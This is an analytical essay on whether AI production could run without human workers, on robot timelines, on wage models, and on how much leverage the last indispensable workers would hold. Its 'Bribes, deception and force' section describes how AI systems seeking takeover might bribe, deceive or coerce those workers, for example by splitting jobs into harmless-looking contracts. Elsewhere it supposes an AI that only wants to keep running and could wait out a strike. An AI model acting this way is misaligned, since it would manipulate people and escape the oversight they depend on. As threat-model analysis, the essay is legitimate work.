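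Current machines fit this pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes "lights-out" factories, which run with almost nobody inside, and says the Japanese robot maker FANUC owns one. Shipyards, by contrast, still rely mostly on human welders inside the hull, where spaces are cramped and each joint has a different shape. Humanoid robots can also fail in places built for people. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two leading roboticists whether the humanoids they had worked on could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was fully solved.

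In *Toward deep automation*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that some of the hardest tasks to automate are also among the least important, because they come up rarely and are not part of the daily flow of work. Factories could therefore need far less labor even if nobody ever built a robot as capable as a person. He thinks it matters more to automate the design and construction of the machines that make the products.

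This is a good argument about cost, but it does less to show that AI could manage without people. A power company might replace a large transformer once in 40 years, so the job hardly affects its wage bill. But if nobody can do the job when the transformer fails, the customers it serves lose power. A rare task matters little only if the owner can postpone it, keep a spare or redesign the equipment so the task never arises. Owners could take one of these steps for many tasks, but they would have to find the tasks first, and some would become obvious only after the people had gone.

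### Replacing most workers at about the same time

Cotra doubts that the hard jobs would be automated one by one. In office work, engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with programs that could do nothing else. Then language models trained on a very broad range of text took on coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. She expects general-purpose robots to take on mining, power-plant construction and machine repair at around the same time too. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI systems could learn new skills from far less data once they did AI research better without people. Automating the production of AI would then mainly require putting AI to work in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

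If she is right, no single human contribution would be needed longest. The robot tests of GPT-6 Astra partly support her, although the model did badly at the delicate work that many repairs require. Inference Magazine's *"And then we get the robots"* argues that even perfect software would run into hard limits, because robot hands are often weak and it is difficult to give one hand both the strength and the precision of a person's. Robots might then take over most jobs at around the same time but still leave people the ones that need a strong, sensitive hand in a tight space.

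Owners would also send the first good robots where they earned the most, such as a fab that was short of technicians, and robots would reach cable work in crawl spaces later. Cotra's account is therefore more convincing about when robots could do each job than about when people would stop doing it. People would probably be needed longest for irregular manual work across many industries, including the repair of chipmaking machines.

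### Why expertise may go before bodies

AI systems may have the knowledge for a job well before they can do the physical work. Forethought points out that office work leaves documents, meeting notes and sometimes screen recordings for AI to learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. In the meantime, an AI that knows how to do a repair could tell a person what to do.

Two recent projects tested this on a small scale. LabOS, developed by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, uses smart glasses to watch a scientist's hands, compare each step with the written procedure and warn of mistakes. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training carried out a procedure to raise the amount of one protein in cells, and a professor could not tell their results from those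 of experts. The result is promising but not independent, because the professor, Le Cong, is one of the system's developers.

The other project, *WeldAR* (Xu and Purnamasari, 2026), built a headset into a welding helmet to show beginners how to correct their movements while they worked. In a test with 24 beginners, the headset improved their welds more than video lessons did. The advantage remained when they welded without help, mainly because they moved the torch at a better speed and held it at a better angle.

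Some skills may be harder to teach through an earpiece, because a beginner would still lack practice. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times, told Nautilus for *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) that good surgery is "more of an art than a science".

### AI that directs human workers

Davidson and Hadshar put human labor guided by AI first in their three stages of industrial growth, before robot factories and nanotechnology. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just carry a phone, and an AI system would advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve the running of whole factories and to coordinate many people on complicated projects. This stage requires better AI but not better robots, so it could begin before the other two.

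Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold:

- Individual workers would produce about twice as much. In studies within single firms, the best manual workers produced 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better organization would add a factor of about three, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average one.
- People who lost office jobs to AI would move into manual work, which might double the number of manual workers.

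Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which the note rounds down. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that the estimate relied too heavily on worker ability following a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the average, good direction could achieve far more than a doubling.

Tenfold may also be too high. The best workers often have strength and practice that instructions cannot provide, and top firms tend to employ better workers, so the first two factors partly count the same gain twice. Workers also need machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the US economy could grow if labor were free and all output went into new factories and equipment. Running every plant around the clock would cut the economy's doubling time from 1.1 years to half a year, so existing equipment could probably produce two or three times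 as much as now. A tenfold increase would require new equipment or much better use of the old.

Companies have begun to sell early versions of AI that directs work. Destro AI, a Brooklyn company, says its warehouse software decides what should happen next and directs robots and people together (Automated Warehouse, *Destro AI launches Agentic AI Brain for logistics workflows*). AI systems have also started to run small businesses. Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic in about mid-2025. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

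This would let a company replace skilled workers with almost anyone who had steady hands and an earpiece. In Emerson's terms, the company would depend on them less because it could get the same service elsewhere. A fab limited to hiring from a few thousand experienced technicians might be able to choose from millions of people. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to narrow the gap between high and low wages, because workers would become easier to substitute for one another. They think manual wages might rise overall, but are less sure if many former office workers compete for the same jobs. They also warn that higher productivity could reduce people's freedom.

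Workers may resist taking instructions from AI. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of what scientists want from AI in hands-on work, found that most interviewees preferred an assistant that stayed in the background unless they were about to make a critical error. One did not want future systems to deprive her of doing "the actual work". Lee thought a society in which AI gave instructions to people with cameras and earpieces would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped people would not put up with it.

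The same equipment could also help automate the workers' manual tasks. LabOS and Destro's smart glasses both collect data to train AI as people work. But video leaves out touch, as Brooks objected, and a robotics researcher told Scientific American that touch sensors remain far behind cameras. Robot makers are betting that cameras will be enough. If they are wrong, companies could learn a technician's procedure from such recordings and still need a person to carry it out by hand.

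### How many people would remain

Perhaps tens of millions of people now sustain AI. Cotra and Lee disagree about how small that number could get before AI needed no one. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough in a world with millions of robots. These people would do odd jobs, like the workers in highly automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions, though he later said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

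Part of the gap comes from how much AI production grows in the meantime. The table starts from an illustrative 30 million workers and shows how many would remain if machines did a given share of the work.

| Share of the work machines do | Output as today | 10 times today's output | 100 times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 1.5 million | 15 million | 150 million |
| 99 percent | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
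| 99.99 percent | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand production, so the number of workers might not fall. Reducing it to Cotra's few thousand workers would require 99.99 percent automation if output stayed the same, and more if output grew.

AI would also need more people if the sites it depends on were far apart. Suppose the AI production stack has 20,000 sites, each of which needs somebody on call day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people per site, or 100,000 in all, even if each is busy for only an hour a week. If every site could wait a few days for help, one team of five could travel between 20 sites, and 5,000 people would be enough. The number of people AI needs therefore depends partly on how long a mine or a substation can stand idle.

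Lee was also thinking of a modern civilization with all its products, and AI would not need all of them. Binder calculates that construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics, which make up about 10 percent of US output now, would make up more than 60 percent in an economy that grew as fast as possible. Such an economy could drop most shops, restaurants and offices, but it would need far more building and metalwork, and so more of the mines that Lee had in mind.

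Lee's best argument is that if a thousand bodies were enough, AI could use robots that failed every week and keep repairing or replacing them. The same reasoning suggests that AI would not depend on Cotra's few thousand people for long, because an owner with so few jobs left to fill could afford a very expensive robot for each one. The number of people needed might stay in the millions for a long time and then fall quickly, staying at a few thousand only briefly.

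### Self-replicating machines based on biology

AI might also bypass robots. Cotra thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research to create small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines could do the work of people before anyone had built enough humanoid robots. In Cotra's most distant scenario, the AI systems run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

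Living things already copy themselves much faster than factories do. Forethought notes that some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that double in less than a day. It also says that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, can build almost any protein from the right genetic instructions.

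One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* calculated how quickly engineered insects could supply the material for "biorobots". A thousand one-milligram insects weigh one gram. If they doubled every two days, they would weigh 2⁵⁰ grams after 100 days, about a billion tonnes, which is enough for 10 billion 100-kilogram robots. The insects would then merge into robots, changing form much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

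The arithmetic is correct, but the insects would need food. At two grams of feed for each gram of insect, they would eat about two-thirds of a year's world grain harvest, half of it in the last two days. Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes one animal into another form, and that he knew of no case in which it merged millions of them. He also doubted that the robots could keep the growth rate of a fly, because larger and more sophisticated animals tend to reproduce more slowly.

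It is also unclear how an AI would tell such creatures what to do. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit flies have no equivalent of machine code, so nobody can write a program for a fly's brain. The Rayshubskiy lab at Harvard's Rowland Institute has steered living flies precisely by triggering their navigation reflexes ("fly microbots" paper, *PNAS*, 2025), but expected it to be some time before swarms did useful chores. Getting a fly to build something would also be much harder than steering it to a spot.

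Another commenter explained that evolution could be a further problem. An organism that makes a product on command spends energy on it, so mutants that ignore the command would reproduce faster and take over. If the designer prevented the organism from evolving, its predators and parasites would keep adapting to it while it stayed the same.

A biological workforce might not end AI's need for chips and electricity either. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* claims that AI could program organisms to do tasks but could not move its own computation into them. The post gives no evidence for this, and Cotra assumes the opposite about her bacteria-like machines. If the claim is right, the organisms would still have to build and run fabs and power plants.

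Cotra thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for the biological route. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something that works, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. They disagree mainly about how quickly very intelligent systems could make discoveries when each experiment takes time. Nobody has built anything close to these biological machines, so they are likely to be ready before robots only if AI first becomes a much better scientist than any person. Even then, the work would start in laboratories where people still do most of the delicate handling, so AI would need at least a few skilled or well-instructed lab workers before it could do without everyone else.

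## How much power the last indispensable workers would have

As machines take over more of AI production, fewer people remain in it, but each of them keeps more machines running. Their leverage could shrink as their number falls, or it could grow until machines no longer need anyone. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the nineteenth century, because small groups of skilled workers have sometimes been able to stop whole industries.

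### When a small group can command a high price

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), imagined a building trade in which only the plasterers go on strike. Builders finish fewer houses, so buyers offer more for each one, while bricks and carpentry cost no more. Builders can then pay at most the price of the house minus the cost of everything else for plastering. Suppose a house sells for $300,000, of which $15,000 pays for plaster work. If the shortage raises the price to $310,000, builders can offer up to $25,000 for the same work, two-thirds more.

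Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage can raise a group's pay this sharply. The group's work must be essential, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Demand for the final product must be "stiff", meaning that buyers will pay much more before going without. The group's pay must be a small part of the product's cost. Finally, the other suppliers must have little choice but to accept less, like bricklayers who can't find other jobs or afford to sit idle.

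People who keep AI running meet most of these conditions today. Robots cannot do general repairs in fabs or data centers, and TSMC's customers want more chips than it can make. Wages are a small part of a fab's cost. If the roughly 2,000 direct jobs in each phase of TSMC's Arizona campus paid $150,000 a year, wages would total $300 million. A fab that costs roughly $20 billion and lasts five years loses $4 billion of its value annually. Doubling everyone's pay would raise the fab's yearly cost, which also includes materials and power, by less than 7 percent. Data center owners are also easy to pressure, because their chips lose value even when idle. If $10 billion of chips become obsolete in six years, the owner loses about $4.6 million for each day they are idle.

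Marshall also described limits on this power. Builders might find people outside the trade who could plaster tolerably well, or buyers might accept houses with less plaster. In AI production, an owner could similarly hire novices and have an AI system guide them through an earpiece, or build data centers that need fewer repairs. Marshall's example covers only a short disturbance, before builders have had time to make larger changes, so it is a better guide to a strike that lasts for weeks than to who holds power over decades.

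### The mechanics in the tobacco factories

The French sociologist Michel Crozier observed this kind of power in the 1950s, when he studied several factories of Seita, the French state's tobacco monopoly. *Michel Crozier's Long March*, an article about the making of his book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, describes this research. Fixed rules governed almost everything in the factories. Seniority decided who got which job, for example, so foremen had few favors to give or withhold.

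Machine breakdowns were the one important thing that management could not plan. Each workshop had about a dozen mechanics, whom the monopoly hired after difficult practical tests, and only they could restart the machines. The operators had to make up for lost production, and the foremen knew too little about the machines to judge a repair. The mechanics protected their position by discouraging operators from touching the machines and not explaining what they did. Drawings and maintenance instructions disappeared from the plants, so only the mechanics knew the right settings.

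Some tacit knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it benefit from keeping it that way. Fab technicians would have a similar reason to object if their employer filmed their hands to train robots.

Crozier's chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes workers as "autonomous actors, each one with his own personal strategy". It also describes a vicious circle in which rules cause problems that managers try to solve with more rules. Every new rule leaves less to chance, which gives more power to those who control whatever is still uncertain. A highly automated fab would take this to an extreme, because software would plan everything except the faults that still needed a person.

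He thought this kind of power tends to undermine itself. Experts are powerful while a problem needs their judgment, and they lose that power once someone turns their knowledge into a rule or a program. The tobacco mechanics may have kept their power unusually long because they worked for a state monopoly, which had no competitors pushing it to replace them.

### A formula for the last human tasks

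Economists often describe production that needs both people and machines with a formula of this kind:

Y = [bL^p + (1 − b)K^p]^(1/p)

Y is output, L is human work and K is machine work. The weight b shows how much the human tasks matter, and p shows how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other. When p is below zero, neither can fully replace the other. As K grows, K^p then shrinks toward zero, and output approaches a ceiling:

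Y → b^(1/p) × L

With p = −1 and b = 0.05, output stays below 20L however many machines there are, and human work becomes more valuable as machines are added. Suppose L is 1 and each unit of work, human or machine, is paid what the last unit of its kind adds to output. With 10 units of machine work, output is 6.9 and people receive 34 percent of the income. With 100 units, output is 16.8 and they receive 84 percent. With 1,000 units, output is 19.6 and they receive 98 percent.

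At b = 0 the formula reduces to Y = K, so the ceiling disappears and people earn nothing. Just before b reaches 0, the outcome depends on the number of machines. In the table, machine work stays at 1,000 units and human work at 1 while machines take over more of the human tasks.

| Weight of human tasks (b) | Output | People's share of income | People's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 98 percent | 19 |
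| 0.01 | 91 | 91 percent | 83 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 50 percent | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9 percent | 83 |
| 0.00001 | 990 | 1 percent | 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With an unlimited number of machines, pay would rise until the last human task disappeared, then drop to zero at once. With 1,000 units, pay would peak earlier and fall while people were still needed. Owners would not keep the last workers for long, because the companies that depend on them most have the most to gain from replacing them. In the table, automating the remaining tasks at b = 0.05 would raise output about 51-fold.

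The 20L ceiling matches Binder's point that production can grow 20-fold while people still do one task in 20. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double every year. At that rate, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the final tasks by then.

Until the economy has grown that much, there would be more people than the remaining jobs require, and they would compete for the work. Workers would therefore have little bargaining power at the start of an industrial boom and much more near its end, if some tasks still required people by then.

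### What economic models find about wages

Korinek and Suh (2024) modeled this competition in detail in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks, and machines can do all those below a level of complexity that rises over time. Wages depend on how fast that level rises compared with how fast the number of machines grows, because automation leaves people fewer tasks, while more machines make the remaining ones more valuable.

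People stay scarcer than machines only if

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. At 95 percent automation, there must be more than 19 units of machine work for each unit of human work. At 99 percent, there must be more than 99. Below that level, some people have to take work that machines can also do, and wages fall to what a machine earns. In one example, with ten times as much machine work as human work, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 percent, although people still do some tasks that no machine can.

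Korinek and Suh simulated four futures.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise, in an economy that grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
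| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Lee expects scattered jobs that machines can't finish, which is closest to the bout-of-automation scenario. In that scenario, people's bargaining position recovers as the number of machines catches up. But when Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, machines can't multiply fast enough. Wages then peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and people stop being scarce after 25. The version closest to the case of the last indispensable workers gives workers different skills. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more, while automation devalues the work of the majority.

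Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that wages can rise while labor's share of output falls, but only up to a point, where wages peak.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a related model to American economic history. In it, "weak links" hold back total output because the scarcest task limits what the others can achieve. Unlimited machine productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by only 18 percent if the rest stayed the same. All income would eventually go to human work if a small share of tasks always required people, but none would if machines could do every task.

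Workers could wait decades to learn whether their position was permanent, because economic growth would at first be similar in these two futures. If machines improve at the pace of the whole private sector since 1950, growth is almost the same in both for the next 75 years. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, growth in the two diverges by about 2060.

The numbers in both papers are rough. Korinek and Suh chose the dates for full automation from one researcher's guess, and in their main model automation advances at a fixed pace, so higher wages do not speed it up. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimate, the gap between how fast machines and humans improve in the private sector falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year.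 But in both papers, the last few percent of tasks matter far out of proportion to their number.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. He had hackers in mind, but a strike by workers at a weak link could stop the chain in the same way.

### What a walkout would do

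A wage measures what one more worker adds, not the effect of many leaving at once in a strike. The difference matters most when people are plentiful. In Korinek and Suh's formula, if 95 percent of tasks are automated, there are ten units of machine work for each unit of human work, and substitution is moderately difficult (p = −1), people are not scarce and earn no more than machines do. The table shows what would happen if some of them stopped work.

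| Share of workers who stop | Loss of output | Pay of those who stay, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 1.1 |
| 90 percent | 21 percent | 19 |
| 99 percent | 73 percent | 216 |
| All | 100 percent | None left |

People could therefore be paid little and still have collective leverage, since together they could stop everything. But nearly everyone would have to strike, and the more people join, the more anyone who keeps working can earn. The calculation assumes that each person can do any of the remaining human tasks. If workers were specialists, a partial strike would do more damage, because the people who stayed could not replace the strikers.

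Workers would also have to coordinate across borders. When American engineers left Chinese fabs in 2022, local engineers took over much of their work. Binder makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that if one place forbids robots, investment moves to another that allows them. The usual reply is that some inputs come from very few places. ASML's staff could cut off the supply of new EUV scanners without help from copper miners or power crews, and governments could support them by banning exports. Such a strike would be easier to organize, but it would affect only new machines.

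A smaller workforce also helps less with coordinating a strike than it seems to. If AI needed only 5,000 people and they went on strike, everyone who could replace them would have to refuse the work too. If an AI system could instruct almost any adult, it would have about 5 billion possible replacements and would need to persuade only one in a million. Training them would take weeks or months, so a sudden strike could still succeed in a job where delays do serious damage.

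### Bribes, deception and force

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because if it needs only thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for AI systems trying to take over.

Bribing the indispensable workers becomes more affordable as their number falls. Paying 3,000 workers $1 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, which a large company could afford. For 30 million workers, the cost would be $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. Even workers loyal to humanity might accept, because they think the danger is exaggerated or expect someone else to take the job if they refuse.

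Deceiving workers could be even easier. A technician who replaces a power unit cannot tell from the hardware what the server is computing, or for whom. An AI system could hire contractors through ordinary companies and give each of them a harmless-looking part of the work. Auditors could trace who ordered the work at a data center or fab, but tracing orders at mines and transport firms would be much harder because they serve the whole economy.

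Force has more obvious weaknesses. Threatening thousands of people in several countries would be hard to hide, and would warn everyone else while police and armies could still respond. Skilled workers can also do a job badly without being caught. The foremen in the tobacco factories could not judge the mechanics' repairs, so a mechanic forced to work could have done a bad repair and blamed the machine. That protection would weaken if an AI system knew the procedure and watched each step through a camera. If Lee is right that AI would still need tens of millions of people, both bribery and force would be much harder.

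### Pay, control and survival

High pay does not give workers control over how AI is used. The tobacco mechanics won independence in their workshops, but the monopoly's management still decided what the factories made. An employer can grant a raise and still make every other decision. Workers can also make political demands, as the Gold Coast strikers did in 1950 when they called for self-government. Owners would probably resist such demands much harder than a raise, which costs a known amount, because giving workers a permanent veto could make them lose the business.

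The last workers might not use their power to help everyone else, either. Binder warns that once governments no longer need their citizens, every state could become like an oil-rich one whose rulers can ignore the public. A state that still needed 5,000 technicians would have a reason to keep them content, but not to listen to the millions whose work it no longer needed, unless the technicians chose to strike on their behalf.

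Being able to stop AI from growing is also different from being able to shut it down. In the formula, output stops as soon as human work does, because the formula leaves out stocks of working equipment. If the last human tasks were all in building new fabs or opening mines, a strike would limit how many AI systems could exist, but it wouldn't shut down those already running. An AI system whose only goal was to keep running could tolerate such a strike for years.

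Companies and governments with rivals would find it harder to wait out a strike. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. An owner whose workers were on strike could therefore fall far behind one whose workers were not. This competition gives workers leverage against each owner separately. The leverage would disappear if one AI system or one government controlled all production, or if the strike stopped every rival equally.

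How long the workers could hold out would depend on their savings and on how long the public could do without AI. A technician on $1 million a year might be able to live without wages for a decade. But if AI systems ran hospitals, payrolls and food deliveries, a strike that shut them down would hurt the public within days, and the public might side with the owners. Marshall's bricklayers gave way because they could not afford to stay idle, and a society that relied on AI services would similarly be unable to go long without them.

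Workers could reduce that pressure by refusing only to install new chips or build new data centers. Existing services would keep running, but so would any AI system that was already dangerous.

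## Whether the window closes slowly or suddenly

Workers whom AI still needs could lose their leverage over decades, as one machine after another takes over their tasks, or within a year or two of the first good general-purpose robots. Withholding an input works only if AI would fail without it before a replacement was ready and before the people withholding it had to give in. How suddenly workers lose their leverage therefore depends on how quickly those three times change.

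### The test at a single moment

The table shows the test applied, with invented numbers, to a point when robots have improved enough to shorten every replacement time but still cannot take over from people immediately.

| Input withheld | Endurance | Replacement time | Holding-out time | Can withholding it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, from data centers only | 10 days | 8 months | 3 weeks | Yes |
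| Repairs | 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | Yes |
| New chips, to stop AI from growing | 2 months | 4 years | 1 year | Yes |
| New chips, to shut down existing AI | 6 years | 4 years | 1 year | No |

If power crews disconnect the data centers, stored energy keeps the centers running for ten days, and machines need eight months to take over the plants. The crews can hold out for three weeks, so they can cause an outage of 11 days. More generally, the longest outage workers can cause is the time they can hold out or the time it takes to replace them, whichever is shorter, minus the time stored supplies last.

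In this example, a chip strike cannot shut down existing AI, because the installed chips last six years and AI-run fabs would have been working for two years by then. The chips already on order run out after two months, though, so the strike could still hold back AI's growth for ten months.

### Letting the replacement times fall

If an input's replacement time R halves every h years and its endurance E stays the same, the leverage ends after

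t = h × log₂(R / E)

years. Repairs need two halvings to get from two years to six months. Electricity and chips for growth each need about 4.6. The next table compares a general-purpose robot that halves every replacement time twice a year with separate technologies that improve at different speeds.

| Input | Leverage ends with general-purpose robots | Leverage ends with separate technologies |
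|---|---|---|
| Repairs | After 1 year | After 2 years (halving every year) |
| Electricity | After 2.3 years | After 9 years (halving every 2 years) |
| New chips, to stop growth | After 2.3 years | After 14 years (halving every 3 years) |

If general-purpose robots replace workers, people lose their leverage over every input within 16 months of losing it over the first. Power crews keep their leverage for seven years after technicians lose theirs if a separate technology replaces each group.

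The window can also seem to close suddenly even though robots improve steadily. In the general-purpose case, a strike at any point in the first 21 months can cause an 11-day outage, because the crews can hold out for only three weeks. Robots get better during that time without changing the outcome of a strike. Over the next six or seven months, the possible outage shrinks from 11 days to nothing.

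### How fast an automated economy could grow

Robots shorten replacement times only once enough of them exist, along with the factories and power plants they need. Binder estimated how fast machines could build all this using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

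The method starts from a government survey of what every industry buys from every other. Binder used the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, and explained the calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*:

1. For each industry, count the goods and services it uses up per dollar of output. Binder could do this for 398 of them.
2. Count the buildings and machines it needs per dollar of yearly output, and how much of them wears out each year.
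3. Replace the workers with machines. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four people. A $425,000 server, including its share of the data center, does the thinking of about 130.
4. Assume that people consume nothing, so that everything left after materials and wear goes into new factories, robots and power plants.
5. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all of them grow at the same rate.

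The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do the last step. In symbols,

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where x lists each industry's output, A holds the materials that industries use up, D the wear, and B their buildings and machines. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains for investment, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at the rate g. For a single industry, suppose each dollar of output uses up 45 cents of materials and 10 cents of wear, and takes 75 cents of capital to produce. The remaining 45 cents allow growth of 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 a year, which doubles output in ln 2 / 0.6, or about 14 months.

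| Binder's assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run as many hours as now | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Plants run at emergency levels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running the same hours as today. Today's economy takes decades to double because a company gains little from building a factory it cannot staff.

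The calculation is least informative about chips, the input whose workers would probably take longest to replace. Binder's capital data cover only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the calculation gives a chip fab the same capital needs as the rest of its group. A reader thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delivery times by expanding chip production earlier. He also conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

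A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that such growth is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Binder assumes that machines can do all the work, so his results cannot show how long people have until machines can.

### The years before the first doubling

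The maximum rate applies to an economy that makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's US economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and would need years to change. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this change for 71 groups of industries, with consumption kept at today's level. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months because the country makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large industry and power plants need a great deal of capital.

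| Utility output compared with today | Plants run as now | Plants run at emergency levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that a new plant starts working as soon as it is paid for. Realistic building times raise the 2.4 years to about four. If people also consume part of the growth, Binder estimates that the first doubling takes four to five years in the most plausible cases, and the second only about two more.

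Holding back investment would buy less time than one might expect. Binder also considers a simpler model in which investors put a fraction s of the economy's output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the sector grows at rate g, and it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

years. Binder finds that investing 13 percent of output doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only seven years, because the automated sector soon finances its own growth.

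AI could stop needing people well before the economy doubled. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year at emergency levels. If 30 million workers sustain AI and one robot replaces four of them, 7.5 million robots would be enough to replace them all. Owners would also have to send those robots to mines, grids and fabs, and teach them the work.

At the start of the boom, however, AI might need people more than before. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and thinks more people might move into factories while the boom lasts. A strike by electricians or crane drivers in those years would delay the machines meant to replace them. Once the robots arrived, these workers could lose that leverage within a year or two.

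### Why physical industry would lag behind software

Binder accepts that companies would take time to adopt the new machines, but he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will happen at all, but for people who rely on their leverage, those few years might be all the time they have left.

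In his debate with Cotra, Lee uses the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved much harder than people expected. Even though the cars now work, Lee expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless. But taxis need permits and public trust, which robots inside a fab or a power plant mostly do not. The example is therefore better evidence of how long the last errors take to remove than of how slowly owners would adopt a finished machine.

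Forethought expects physical production to speed up later and more slowly than software. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and AI chips double their computing power per dollar about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that a comparable doubling in robot technology takes one to four years. The larger difference is that a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, while the maker of the first perfect humanoid robot would still need years to build millions.

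If this is right, AI systems could surpass people at planning, persuasion and engineering for several years while still needing them for physical work. The window would then stay open longer after AI became dangerous, but the systems would have those years to work out how to do without people. When they could do so would depend on whichever human-supplied input took longest to replace, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model.

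Some readers of Binder's first post doubted that anyone would want such fast growth. One asked who would buy a car every other day, and another answered that an arms race has no natural limit. The motive for growth affects how long the window lasts, because a country preparing for war would put its first robots into factories and power plants, while one that wanted comfort might put many of them into homes.

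### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Davidson and Hadshar also start with a doubling time of about a year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about half the value of its physical capital, so at that rate it could replace all its capital in two years. Running factories day and night and having AI manage them better might cut this to a year or less.

In their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, and would pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories cost more than existing ones and take time to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

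They have only limited confidence in these results. After discussing how the estimates would carry over to the real world, they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is longer than the one year they give elsewhere. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong.

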